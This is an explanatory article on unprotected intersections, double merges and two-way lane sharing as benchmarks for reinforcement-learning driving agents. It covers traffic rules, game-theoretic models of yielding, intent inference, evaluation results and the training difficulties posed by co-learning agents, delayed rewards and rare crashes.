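# Unprotected Intersections and Merges as Tests for Learned Driving Agents

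## The three driving situations and how they became tests

Unprotected intersections, double merges and two-way lane sharing are three situations in which drivers have to settle among themselves who goes first. At an *unprotected* junction or turn, no signal stops conflicting traffic, so the driver must find a gap or negotiate one. A *double merge* is a shared stretch of road that vehicles enter from both sides, where some must cross to the opposite side before it splits. *Two-way lane sharing* means driving where oncoming vehicles may use the same strip of road, as on a narrow street or when passing an obstacle. Traffic rules cover only part of each situation. How drivers settle the rest is hard to write down as instructions for a computer, so researchers who train driving software by trial and error use these situations as tests.

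In the scenes below, traffic keeps to the right. In Britain it keeps left, so a British right turn corresponds to an American left turn.

### The unprotected intersection

A car waits in the middle of a junction to turn left. Its light is green, but there is no left-turn arrow, and the oncoming cars also have a green light. The car must cross the oncoming lane and, a moment later, a pedestrian crossing that someone is stepping onto. A junction with traffic lights can therefore still leave a left turn unprotected. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviours, the unprotected left turn has the highest safety load because the driver must keep a gap to oncoming traffic, avoid people on the crossing and hold the car stable through the arc within the same few seconds.

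Under section 21801 of the California Vehicle Code, the turning driver must yield to oncoming vehicles "close enough to constitute a hazard" until the turn is possible "with reasonable safety". The section doesn't define either phrase in metres or seconds. Once the driver has yielded and signalled, the driver may turn, and oncoming drivers must then yield to the turning car. The drivers therefore have to agree, without speaking, on when the right of way passes from one to the other.

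At intersections without lights, the California Vehicle Code's *Right-of-Way* chapter gives priority to whoever is already in the intersection, and when two cars arrive at the same time, the driver on the left yields. This rule can fail when there are three cars. *Confident but incomplete*, a study of drivers at T-intersections, examines a case under the similar "right-before-left" rule in which two cars want to turn left, a third wants to go straight, and each must yield to another. The result may be a *deadlock*, in which vehicles wait for one another and none proceeds.

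The rules give British drivers even less guidance. Under the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should look out for unmarked junctions where nobody has priority, and the code's rules never confer right of way but only advise when to give way. Under the code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, two drivers turning right across each other's path can pass either behind or in front of one another, though the other car's position may determine which is possible.

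Traffic engineers have a standard account of what a waiting driver does, which they call *gap acceptance*. Troutbeck and Brilon, in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, a handbook chapter, measure a gap as the time between successive vehicles in the stream that has priority. The *critical gap* is the shortest one that a driver will accept; their example is 4 seconds. The *follow-up time* is the average interval at which queued cars then follow each other into a long gap, and in another of their examples it comes to 2.33 seconds. Put the two together and a 10-second gap admits three cars: the first needs 4 seconds, the second brings the total to 6.33, the third to 8.66, and a fourth would need almost 11. Streams of traffic also have ranks. A rank 1 stream yields to nobody, and a rank 4 stream, such as the left turn out of a side street at a four-way junction, yields to everyone else. (Newer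 texts such as *Unsignalized Intersections* use the term "critical headway" for much the same quantity.)

The theory was built to estimate how many cars a junction can handle, and crude assumptions are acceptable for that purpose. It assumes that all drivers share one critical gap and apply it every time. Troutbeck and Brilon call this unrealistic but keep it because more realistic drivers would change the predictions by only a few percent. That justification doesn't extend to a car deciding whether to go *now*. An observer can't directly measure a particular driver's critical gap, which lies somewhere between the longest gap the driver has refused and the one the driver finally took. The basic model also assumes that drivers on the main road never slow down to let someone in.

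### The double merge

Two roads join, run side by side for a short distance and separate again. A car from the left-hand road has to leave on the right, while the car next to it, from the right-hand road, has to leave on the left. The two cars have to swap sides before the roads separate, and other cars ahead and behind are trying to do the same.

The name comes from *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016). The paper's calculation assumes a merge area of 100 metres and a speed of about 60 km/h, which gives a car a little over six seconds to get across. A car that fails either leaves on the wrong road or stops just before the split and waits for a gap. *SMARTS* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the driving simulator of that name, cites a video of a real autonomous car stuck at that spot. It also lists questions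 a driver has to answer on the way, such as whether to drive on or wait for a gap, whether to push in where there isn't really room, and whether a neighbouring car is drifting over to trade places.

Responsibility usually falls on the driver changing lanes, who under the Highway Code should first make sure the move will not force another road user to alter course or speed. This rule settles who should yield when one car changes lanes and the other stays in its lane, but not in a double merge, where both cars are changing lanes and have the same duty. Merging in turn, one car from each side, is recommended at very low speeds, for instance before road works, but not at high speed.

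*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) attributes the difficulty to traffic laws, which mostly assign liability after the fact (a merging driver is responsible for not hitting a car going straight) and don't specify when right of way passes from one driver to the other. According to the paper, most people follow a rough convention that the space belongs to whoever can occupy it faster and more easily.

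Gap acceptance also applies to lane changes, where the gap is measured in metres along the neighbouring lane. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of more than 3,000 lane changes in ordinary traffic. The median accepted gap was about 8 metres, less than two car lengths, and depended strongly on the difference in speed. In dense traffic, a vehicle that waits for a much larger gap may not get across before the road splits.

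### Two-way lane sharing

Parked vans line one side of a residential street and leave room for only one car. Two cars approach from opposite ends. Under the Highway Code, the driver with the vans on their side gives way to oncoming vehicles. If there are vans on both sides, both drivers should give way, so the rule doesn't settle who goes first.

On a single-track road, the Highway Code advises drivers to pull into a passing place on the left or wait opposite one on the right, to give way to traffic coming uphill where possible, and to reverse if necessary. If the road is level and each car has a passing place the same distance behind it, the drivers have to work out between themselves who reverses.

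Even when the right of way is clear, drivers may choose to give it up. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (2024) studies a two-lane road with one lane blocked, where vehicles on the free lane have right of way. A driver who yields to one car can wait a long time while others behind that car come through as well. The paper concludes that the main problem in dense traffic is keeping the disadvantage of yielding small enough for drivers to accept, and that finding a suitable moment to yield is easier.

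### The vocabulary of learning by trial and error

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does. The systems discussed here learn this rule through *reinforcement learning* instead of having it written by hand. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a sequence of rounds in which the learner observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and enters a new state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Designers choose what to reward. In SMARTS, the raw signal is the distance a car has covered along its route in each time step, and researchers can combine it with feedback on events such as a collision or leaving the road.

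An *episode* is one simulated run, ending at arrival, a crash or the time limit. The *ego vehicle* is the one the policy under test drives. *Background traffic* means all vehicles that are neither under test nor in training; Zhou and colleagues call them social vehicles.

In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, or MARL, several vehicles learn in the same scene. One common form is *self-play*, in which copies or earlier versions of the learning policy drive the other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split their simulated cars into two groups, trained one against the other, and swapped the roles for ten rounds. More recent work tends to be simpler in design and much larger in scale. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single policy that controls all the learning vehicles and has already trained on 100 billion simulated steps.

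### Driving as a Markov game

Researchers usually write this arrangement down as a *partially observable Markov game*. In the notation of Wei and colleagues it has seven parts, four that belong to the scene as a whole and three that each agent $i$ has for itself:

$$\mathcal{G} = \big(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, P, \gamma;\ (\mathcal{A}^i, \mathcal{O}^i, r^i) \text{ for each } i\big)$$

The left turn from earlier, with one turning car and one oncoming car, is enough to give each symbol a meaning.

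- $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, meaning the vehicles that make decisions. There are two in the example. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, train with 32 in each scene.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states. A state $s_t$ is the full situation at time $t$, including where both cars are, how fast they are moving and where each is heading.
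- $\mathcal{A}^i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. Marvi and colleagues allow 91, from seven levels of acceleration combined with thirteen steering positions.
- $\mathcal{O}^i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive. The turning car can detect the other car's position, heading and speed, but not its destination or its driver's patience.
- $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state: $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$. The bold $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the *joint* action, the choices of all agents at time $t$ taken together.
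- $r^i$ is agent $i$'s reward, which may also depend on what the others do.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At the commonly used value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its full weight.

Each agent's policy should then make the expected discounted sum of its rewards as large as possible:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

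"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. "Partially observable" means that each agent has to act on its observation $o_t^i$ because the full state is hidden from it. The designer chooses how much to hide. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), agents see 50 metres around them and have no memory of earlier moments, so a car that has been slowing down for two seconds looks the same to them as one that has been driving at that speed all along. The model is called a "game" because the outcome depends on the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$, so the value of the turning car's action depends on what the other cars do. If the turning car accelerates while the oncoming car brakes, both get where they are going, but they may crash if both accelerate.

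The same model is also called a *partially observable stochastic game*, and some definitions spell out more of its components. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adds an observation function $Z^i$, which gives the probability of each observation, and symbols such as $H$ and $b_0$, which conventionally stand for the episode length and the distribution of starting states.

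### From a robot race to a benchmark

Autonomous cars were tested at junctions without signals well before learned policies were common. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest for driverless cars on a closed course in California, and eleven teams reached the final. According to the agency's account in *The DARPA Urban Challenge*, one qualifying course was a series of four-way stops where each car had to recognise the other vehicles, work out the order of precedence and go when its turn came. Because a fixed rule sets the order at a four-way stop, the exercise mostly tested whether a car could perceive the scene correctly and apply that rule.

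Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the double merge in 2016 because it has no such order. They considered it notoriously hard to handle by rules of thumb or by enumerating every path that every car might take, and they used it to demonstrate a partly learned policy. They presented the work as a demonstration and left a reproducible comparison with other methods to future work. The simulator, the planning software and some of the data were proprietary, so outsiders could not run the scenario and get a score.

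In 2020, Zhou and colleagues at Huawei, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and University College London set out to replace the small one-off simulations used in the field, which they complained nobody maintained or reused. They also had problems on real roads in mind. Press reports on trials by Waymo, the robotaxi company, described trouble with unprotected left turns and highway merges. In 57% of the 2018 California crashes involving autonomous cars, another vehicle rear-ended the autonomous car, and in 29% another vehicle sideswiped it. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the autonomous cars' excessive caution, which is plausible, but figures on who hit whom don't establish the cause.

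Their open-source simulator came with three scenarios, which they presented as increasingly hard and as requiring "non-trivial interactive capabilities". Every learning car has its own start and its own goal, and shares the road with the other learning cars and, in half of the trials, with background traffic. The missions are these:

- **Two-way traffic.** Cars start in either of two opposite lanes and drive straight to the other end without hitting each other or the background traffic.
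- **Double merge.** Cars enter the shared section from one side and must leave it on the opposite side.
- **Unprotected intersection.** Cars start on any of the four roads that meet at a junction, pass through it and continue on another road.

The order of difficulty is the designers' judgement, and their results don't always follow it. With background traffic present, one of their algorithms crashed more often on the two-way road than in the double merge. The junction mission covers any passage through the junction, so right turns and straight crossings count towards the same score as the left turn across oncoming traffic.

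The two-way mission in SMARTS departs furthest from the situation it stands for. Each direction has its own lane, so a car that stays in its lane conflicts with oncoming traffic only if an oncoming car leaves its own. A policy can therefore complete the mission without ever having to choose between pushing through and yielding. Other researchers have built encounters in which two cars need the same strip of road. In *MADRaS* (2020), a simulator based on a racing game, two learning cars have to coordinate to get through a gap between parked cars. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) sends the ego vehicle and an oncoming car towards a narrow corridor, where the ego vehicle must either push through first or yield. The right choice depends on how far each car is from the corridor and how assertively the other one drives. In the trials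 where the oncoming car was closer and intent on pushing through, only the paper's own method got the ego vehicle to its goal within the time limit.

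## Why the right move depends on the other driver

In the corridor trials, whether driving on was the right choice depended on which car was oncoming. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, has a standard model for this conflict called *Chicken*. The name comes from the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

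### The two-driver game

Two cars reach a strip of road that only one can use at a time. Each driver chooses to go or to yield without knowing the other's choice. Suppose a driver's payoff is 1 for going while the other yields, 0 for yielding while the other goes, −1 if both wait, and −100 if both go and crash. The first number in each cell below is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

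| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

If A expects B to go, A should yield, because 0 beats −100. If A expects B to yield, A should go, because 1 beats −1. The same reasoning holds for B. Two outcomes are therefore stable: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. In either case, a driver who switched alone would do worse, dropping from 1 to −1 or from 0 to −100. Game theorists call such an outcome a *Nash equilibrium*.

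The two equilibria are mirror images, so a driver who has worked out both still doesn't know which one to play. A convention such as "the driver on the left yields" selects one using a difference that both drivers can see. It needs little enforcement, because following the rule is each driver's best choice once they expect the other to follow it. A driver who is on the left in half of all meetings averages a payoff of 0.5 per meeting. "The car going uphill has priority" would work equally well, provided both drivers use the same rule. Cars that train together can settle on a rule that other drivers don't know.

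Now take away every visible difference. Both drivers are in the same position, so suppose each goes with the same probability $p$. The expected payoffs are:

$$\text{going: } (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-100) = 1 - 101p$$

$$\text{yielding: } (1-p)\cdot(-1) + p\cdot 0 = p - 1$$

A sensible driver would always choose the action with the larger expected payoff, so the drivers will mix going and waiting only if the two payoffs are equal. Setting $1 - 101p = p - 1$ gives $p = 2/102 = 1/51$, or just under 2%. Both drivers then wait in $(50/51)^2$ of meetings, about 96%. Exactly one goes in a little under 4%, and both go in one of every $51^2 = 2{,}601$ meetings.

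This third equilibrium is bad for both drivers. Each averages about −0.98, barely better than the −1 they would get if both always yielded and far below the 0.5 that a convention would give them. If they tried again with the same odds after every stand-off, it would take about 26 rounds on average before at least one driver moved, and in 1 of 101 cases both would move at once.

The result also depends on the stakes. If a stand-off costs $w$ and a crash costs $c$, the same steps give

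$$p = \frac{1+w}{1+w+c}$$

If the penalty for a crash rises from 100 to 1,000, each driver goes once in 501 meetings. Crashes become about a hundred times rarer, but both drivers now wait in 99.6% of meetings. A designer who tries to reduce crashes only by raising the penalty should expect both drivers to wait more often.

### Caution that gets nowhere

Two cautious cars can deadlock. A cautious car among assertive drivers fails differently. If the other drivers know that it always yields, their best reply is always to go, and the cautious car scores 0 for as long as the traffic lasts.

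Soni and Fox (2026) report in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that pedestrians soon learn they can push in front of a robot programmed to stop for every obstacle. As a remedy, Soni and Fox tested a version of the game of Chicken played in turns. On each turn, the vehicle and the pedestrian each choose to move fast or slow. The payoffs of a turn are the expected values of the turns that would follow, so the game is solved backwards from the point of collision. Both players should become more likely to yield as they approach each other, but neither should ever be certain to yield, because the small remaining chance that one won't yield gives the other a reason to.

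Soni and Fox then had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a real self-driving vehicle. The chance that a pedestrian had already yielded rose from about zero at 4 metres to almost one near the collision point, much as the model predicts. But the stakes were far lower than in traffic. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second with a safety operator on board, and the best fit implied that pedestrians considered a "collision" only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that pedestrians were partly avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, in which case a vehicle might get pedestrians to yield by coming uncomfortably close, without a real risk of a crash.

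Robots can also freeze when nobody is exploiting them. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the *freezing robot problem*, in which the planning software rates every path through a dense enough crowd as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Uncertainty about where people will walk forces the robot to keep clear of a great deal of floor, but Trautman argues that better prediction of individuals wouldn't solve the problem. If a row of people approaches shoulder to shoulder, a robot that predicts each person's path exactly still finds no gap, because the gap appears only when the people make room for it. The software has to model how the people and the robot *jointly* avoid each other.

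In 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as Trautman's best cooperative planner. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. So too much caution was both slower and less safe, at least for a small robot indoors.

The opposite mistake is to count on others to make room. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) found that an earlier planner with no collisions in a crowd simulator was unsafe in 17% of runs against a recorded crowd. The paper attributes this to simulated people who step aside too readily. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes both errors in car planners. Planners that first predict the other cars and then plan around them tend to be too timid, while those that plan for all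 the cars together tend to be overconfident, often because they assume the other cars will comply.

The planner by Distelzweig and colleagues approximates an equilibrium by repeatedly letting each vehicle in turn choose its best reply to the others. In the two-driver game, this procedure settles on whichever equilibrium the starting assumptions favour, but the human driver may be following the other one. The planner therefore keeps comparing the other car's movement with the game-based prediction. When they disagree, it gives that prediction less weight and falls back on the ordinary, more cautious forecast. The planner scored 11% better than earlier planners on a set of highly interactive lane changes.

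### Working out what the other driver intends

With the payoffs in the table, going is better only if the chance that the other driver goes is below 1 in 51, so a driver must be more than 98% sure that the other will yield. At even odds, going is worth −49.5 on average and yielding −0.5. To get from even odds to 98%, a driver needs evidence that is 50 times as likely to come from someone who will yield as from someone who won't.

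Most of that evidence comes from movement. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) covers 701 observed encounters between drivers and pedestrians in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Drivers rarely honked or flashed their lights, and both groups rarely used hand gestures. Pedestrians reported relying more on what the vehicle did than on signals from the driver. Earlier studies cited in the paper identify changes of speed, stopping and inching forward as the important cues at intersections. Drivers may read other drivers somewhat differently than pedestrians do, but they have the same cues available.

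An oncoming driver who slows early is offering the turning driver the gap. A driver who edges forward is signaling an intention to go and testing whether the other driver will give way. Either signal can be misread, because a driver may slow down for an unrelated reason or edge forward only to see better.

Drivers also differ in how much they care about the other person's delay. Psychologists measure this as *social value orientation*, which Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write as an angle $\varphi$ that weighs a driver's own reward $r_1$ against the other driver's reward $r_2$:

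$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, r_2$$

At 0° the driver is an egoist and counts only $r_1$. At 45° both rewards count equally, and in the two-driver game such a driver doesn't mind who goes first as long as somebody does. Beyond 45° the driver would rather let the other through. At −45° the driver is competitive and cares only about getting a higher reward than the other driver. Taken literally, the formula makes going the better choice whatever the other driver does, because a crash lowers both rewards equally and leaves neither driver ahead. Schwarting and colleagues keep safety constraints separate from these weights in their planner. The right response to an oncoming car therefore depends on an angle that nobody can observe directly.

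A driver's orientation can be estimated from the car's movement, and the estimate improves predictions of its path. Schwarting and colleagues predicted each car's path in 92 recorded merges by human drivers on a Los Angeles highway. Modelling the drivers as egoists in a game cut the error by 5% compared with a forecast without interaction. Adding an estimate of each driver's orientation, updated during the merge, brought the reduction to 25%. Merging drivers were on average more competitive than the drivers around them.

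The angle probably describes how a driver is behaving at that moment more than their character. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues show in detail, the second driver looks egoistic at two seconds, prosocial at five when dropping back to open a gap, and egoistic again once the first car is in. Their evidence is also weaker for left turns than for merges, because it comes from a simulation in which two egoistic cars drive on and an altruistic third slows to let the autonomous car turn. Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023) provide some support for junctions without signals. In *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, they found that orientation characterizes encounters between vehicles better than measures such as speed do.

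*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) models merging pairs through the risk each driver perceives and the communication between them. Unlike the two-driver game, it does not assume that drivers are rational and maximize a payoff. The game still helps show why the problem is hard, but its 1-in-51 threshold is not a forecast of what people do.

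### What differs between the three situations

By law, the equilibrium in an unprotected left turn is that the oncoming car goes and the turning car waits. The turning driver watches for an opening, such as a long gap or an oncoming driver who slows. Each new oncoming car has a new driver to judge, and the tenth second of waiting is little worse than the first. But once the turning car has started across the oncoming lane, it can't easily back out. An oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop under firm braking, plus the distance it covers before its driver reacts. If it is any closer than that, it can't stop in time even if its driver wants to yield.

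In a double merge, neither driver has priority, and both commit gradually. Early on, a driver can yield by slowing slightly and moving in behind the other car. Near the split, yielding may mean stopping in moving traffic or leaving on the wrong road. This corresponds to a rising $w$ in the formula above. If the penalty for a stand-off rises from 1 to 10 for both drivers, each driver's probability of going rises from about 2% to about 10%, and the probability that both go rises from 1 in 2,601 to about 1 in 100.

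On an ordinary on-ramp only one lane ends, so both drivers can see which of them is running out of room. In Schwarting and colleagues' simulated on-ramp merge, the autonomous car couldn't tell how cooperative its neighbour was until it neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to react to each other. Its estimate then quickly settled on the true value, but little road was left. In a double merge, both drivers run out of road at the same place, so they don't even have that difference in room to go by.

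On a narrow street, who should wait often depends on which side the vans are parked on. If both drivers enter anyway at low speed, they usually end up nose to nose, and one of them has to reverse. The penalty for that might be 10 instead of 100. With this lower penalty, the formula gives each driver a 1-in-6 chance of going, so both enter more often, in about 3% of meetings.

The narrow street also shows most clearly how *occlusion*, a blocked line of sight, changes the game. Drivers who can't see each other can't signal to each other, so each has to guess whether anyone is coming. Vans or a bend may hide the oncoming car until both drivers have committed. Two cars doing 30 km/h each close a 50-metre gap in three seconds. At a junction, the usual obstruction is a vehicle waiting to turn left from the opposite side. Edging forward then serves a third purpose, which is to get a better view.

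### A planner that probes

If edging forward reveals what the other driver will do, a planner should be able to use it deliberately. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, built one that does. It works in a loop:

1. The planner generates many candidate manoeuvres by making random changes to its current plan.
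2. A traffic model trained on real driving generates several ways in which the surrounding cars might respond to each kind of manoeuvre.
3. The planner weighs these responses by their likelihood and adds up the expected costs, including the probability of a collision.
4. It combines the candidates, giving cheaper ones more weight, carries out the first step and starts again.

Probing with an assertive move helps the planner because drivers who will yield soon start to behave differently from drivers who won't. The forecast after such a move is less spread out, which tends to lower the estimated risk of a crash. The planner therefore has a reason to probe even though it gets no bonus for gathering information.

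Mustafa and colleagues tested the full planner on an unprotected left turn across dense simulated traffic, with oncoming drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. The four baselines used the same traffic model and basic planner, with part of the reasoning removed. Each planner had 20 runs.

| Planner | Crashes | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Probing planner | 0 (0%) | 1 (5%) |
| Predicts the other cars first, then plans | 1 (5%) | 3 (15%) |
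| Predicts responses to its previous plan only | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) |
| Considers only the likeliest response | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) |
| Considers several responses but doesn't update their odds | 2 (10%) | 6 (30%) |

With 20 runs per planner, a single run changes a rate by five percentage points. A planner with a true crash rate of 10% in left turns would still complete 20 of them without a crash about one time in eight. Even the widest gap in the table, one deadlock against six, could be luck. If two equally good planners had seven deadlocks between them, the split would be at least that uneven about one time in eleven.

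The case is stronger when the on-ramp merge, which Mustafa and colleagues tested in the same way, is counted too. The probing planner had no crashes there either, while the baselines crashed in 10% to 25% of runs. Over both situations that makes no crashes in 40 runs, against 20 in 160 for the baselines. In a third test, merging into an occupied neighbouring lane, it completed 75% of merges and the best baseline 62.5%. (The text gives 20 runs for this test as well, but the percentages fit 16.)

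In the on-ramp tests, the three baselines that modeled their own influence on the other driver crashed most often, because they predicted that the approaching car would give way. The baseline that ignored its influence crashed less but took about 40% longer to merge than the probing planner. Planning around other drivers' reactions is dangerous if the planner is too certain what those reactions will be. One limit on all of these results is that a formula controls the other cars, so they respond to probing consistently, and people may not.

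### Language models under hidden intent

*Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) sets a similar problem for language models. The model reads a description of the scene, with positions, speeds and recent movements, and chooses an action every half second. The other road user has a hidden intention, drawn anew for each episode. A car at a junction will drive through or yield, a pedestrian will cross or only lurch towards the road, and a car on the highway will or won't make room for a merge. Six models each played 200 episodes of each situation.

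Qwen3-30B had the highest average success rate, 0.68, but no model did well in all three situations. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 98% of the junction episodes but only 17% of the pedestrian ones, mostly because it kept waiting until time ran out. In the merge, all six models scored between 0.39 and 0.56, below the 0.64 that a car achieves by always driving on. A policy of always stopping never succeeded in any situation, and 52% of its junction episodes ended in a crash, perhaps because of where the simulated car came to rest.

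At the junction, Mistral Small chose the right manoeuvre for the other car's intention 92% of the time but succeeded in only 58% of episodes. In a harder version, the other car first acts as if it had the opposite intention. Qwen's success rate fell from 90% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 90% to 60%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 100%, apparently because it waited until the other car had committed to a manoeuvre.

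Kumar also wrote a short set of rules that respond to the other road user's behaviour, and they beat every fixed policy in all three situations. This is weak evidence that inferring intent helps, since Kumar included a situation in the test only if the rules beat the fixed policies. The bluffing results are more informative, though they evidently come from separate runs, because Qwen starts from 0.90 there and scores 0.83 in the main results.

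The work is an informal, one-person side project, and some of its figures are inconsistent. The rules succeed in 89% of junction episodes in one table and 100% in another, and three of the models beat the lower figure. With 200 episodes per score, the large differences are still reliable. The models were small or already dated in June 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do.

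## Why these situations are hard to learn by trial and error

The two-driver game assumes that each driver knows the payoffs and reasons from them. A policy starts training without that information and has to learn it from its rewards. Learning this way works poorly in traffic, partly because the other cars may be learning at the same time.

### Other learners change the problem

In the earlier game, going is the better choice only if the other car goes in fewer than 1 in 51 meetings. When training starts, both policies act roughly at random, so each car goes about half the time and both learn to yield. Once each goes rarely enough, going becomes the better choice and both start learning to go. Each car learns the correct response to how the other behaved earlier in training, but the other's policy has changed since then.

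Usually some chance difference breaks the symmetry. One car starts to go slightly more often, so the other does better by yielding, and the pair settles into a convention. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al., 2026) warns that such a convention may work well and still be alien to humans.

Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, call this the *moving target problem*. The same action in the same observed state can lead to different rewards and next states, depending on how far along the other agents are in their training. A learner also can't easily tell whether a rise in its reward came from its own change or another agent's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that a policy's expected return can change even if the policy and the simulator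 stay the same. The proofs that standard single-agent methods converge therefore no longer apply, so training may still succeed but isn't guaranteed to.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduced the problem by training their two groups of cars alternately. While one group learned, the other kept its policy fixed, so the learning cars faced a policy that changed only between rounds. Other designs give the learners extra information about one another during training. Changing traffic also helps, because the cars a policy trains against improve along with it, and the encounters get harder without anyone having to design them. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum.

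### The reward comes late

In the 2016 double merge, a car learns which side it must end up on 300 metres before the 100-metre merge area. At 16 metres per second, with ten decisions a second, that gives

$$\frac{300 + 100\ \text{m}}{16\ \text{m/s}} \times 10\ \text{decisions/s} = 250\ \text{decisions}.$$

The car may find out only at the end whether dropping back at decision 40 was a good idea. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues train with a *policy gradient*, which estimates how to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ from complete episodes:

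$$\hat{\nabla} = R(\bar{s}) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the whole episode, $R(\bar{s})$ its total reward and $T$ the number of decisions. Each term of the sum is the adjustment that would make the action $a_t$ more likely in the state $s_t$. If the merge succeeds and the reward is positive, the update pushes towards all 250 actions, including the ones that nearly spoiled the merge. It takes many episodes for the useful actions to become more likely than the rest. If the reward is fixed and each decision adds equal noise, the noise in the sum grows with the square root of $T$, so 250 decisions give about three times as much noise as 25.

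A common remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, roughly the reward the car could have expected, so that only the difference affects learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this and prove that the gradient estimate is correct on average without the Markov assumption, so the result holds even if other drivers behave in ways that the current state doesn't explain. But the estimate is correct only for the traffic that produced the data. If the other cars have since changed their policies, it may point in the wrong direction.

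When several agents learn together, it can also be unclear whose action earned the reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents that share a reward for collecting items. If one walks away from an item just as the other picks one up, training reinforces walking away. Similarly, a car that barges into a merge may get credit for a merge that succeeded because another car braked.

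Discounting adds to the difficulty. At a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward 250 decisions away has about 8% of its original weight, so the learner tends to favor sooner rewards. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) limited red lights in training to ten seconds because running longer ones could have been worthwhile for the agent. Its simulator, Gigaflow, uses steps of 0.3 seconds, which would cut the same merge from 250 decisions to about 83.

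### Crashes are rare and costly

Suppose an episode ends in a crash with probability $p$ and then earns $-r$, while every other episode earns between −1 and 1. Crashes then lower the average reward by $pr$, which is only 0.001 when $p = 10^{-6}$ and $r = 1{,}000$. Turning one more failed merge in a thousand into a success raises the average by 0.002, so training would favor a policy that does this even if it also causes those crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$ to prevent this.

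A penalty of that size makes the reward extremely noisy. Their variance result is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(\bar{s})] \ \ge\ p r^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \ \approx\ p r^2.$$

If $p = 10^{-6}$ and $r = 10^7$, then $pr^2$ is $10^8$ and the term subtracted from it is only about 121. The variance is therefore about $10^8$ and the standard deviation about 10,000, while ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1.

The true average reward in this example is about −10. A batch of a million episodes contains one crash on average, but 37% of such batches contain none, so the policy looks perfectly safe. In a batch with two crashes, the average reward is about −20. Reducing the standard error of the average to 1 would take 100 million episodes, and even that error is far too large to detect a slightly better way of merging. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest aiming for a crash probability of one in a billion, a thousand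 times lower than in this example.

One in a million is not an exotic figure. At 400 metres per episode it means one crash per 400,000 km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. (A double merge is presumably riskier than an average stretch of road.)

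Training with a moderate penalty may still work despite the variance result. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a penalty of at most 2.6 for hitting a vehicle at 16 metres per second, against a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint reached. For many of the cars, a collision also ends the drive, so they can't earn further rewards. If careful driving gets a car to its goal nearly as fast as reckless driving does, a small penalty may be enough to make crashes rare. But a designer can't guarantee that there will be no crashes just by raising $r$.

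The problem also gets worse as the agents improve. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* act randomly at first and crash often, so they have plenty of crashes to learn from, but a policy that crashes once in a million episodes has almost none.

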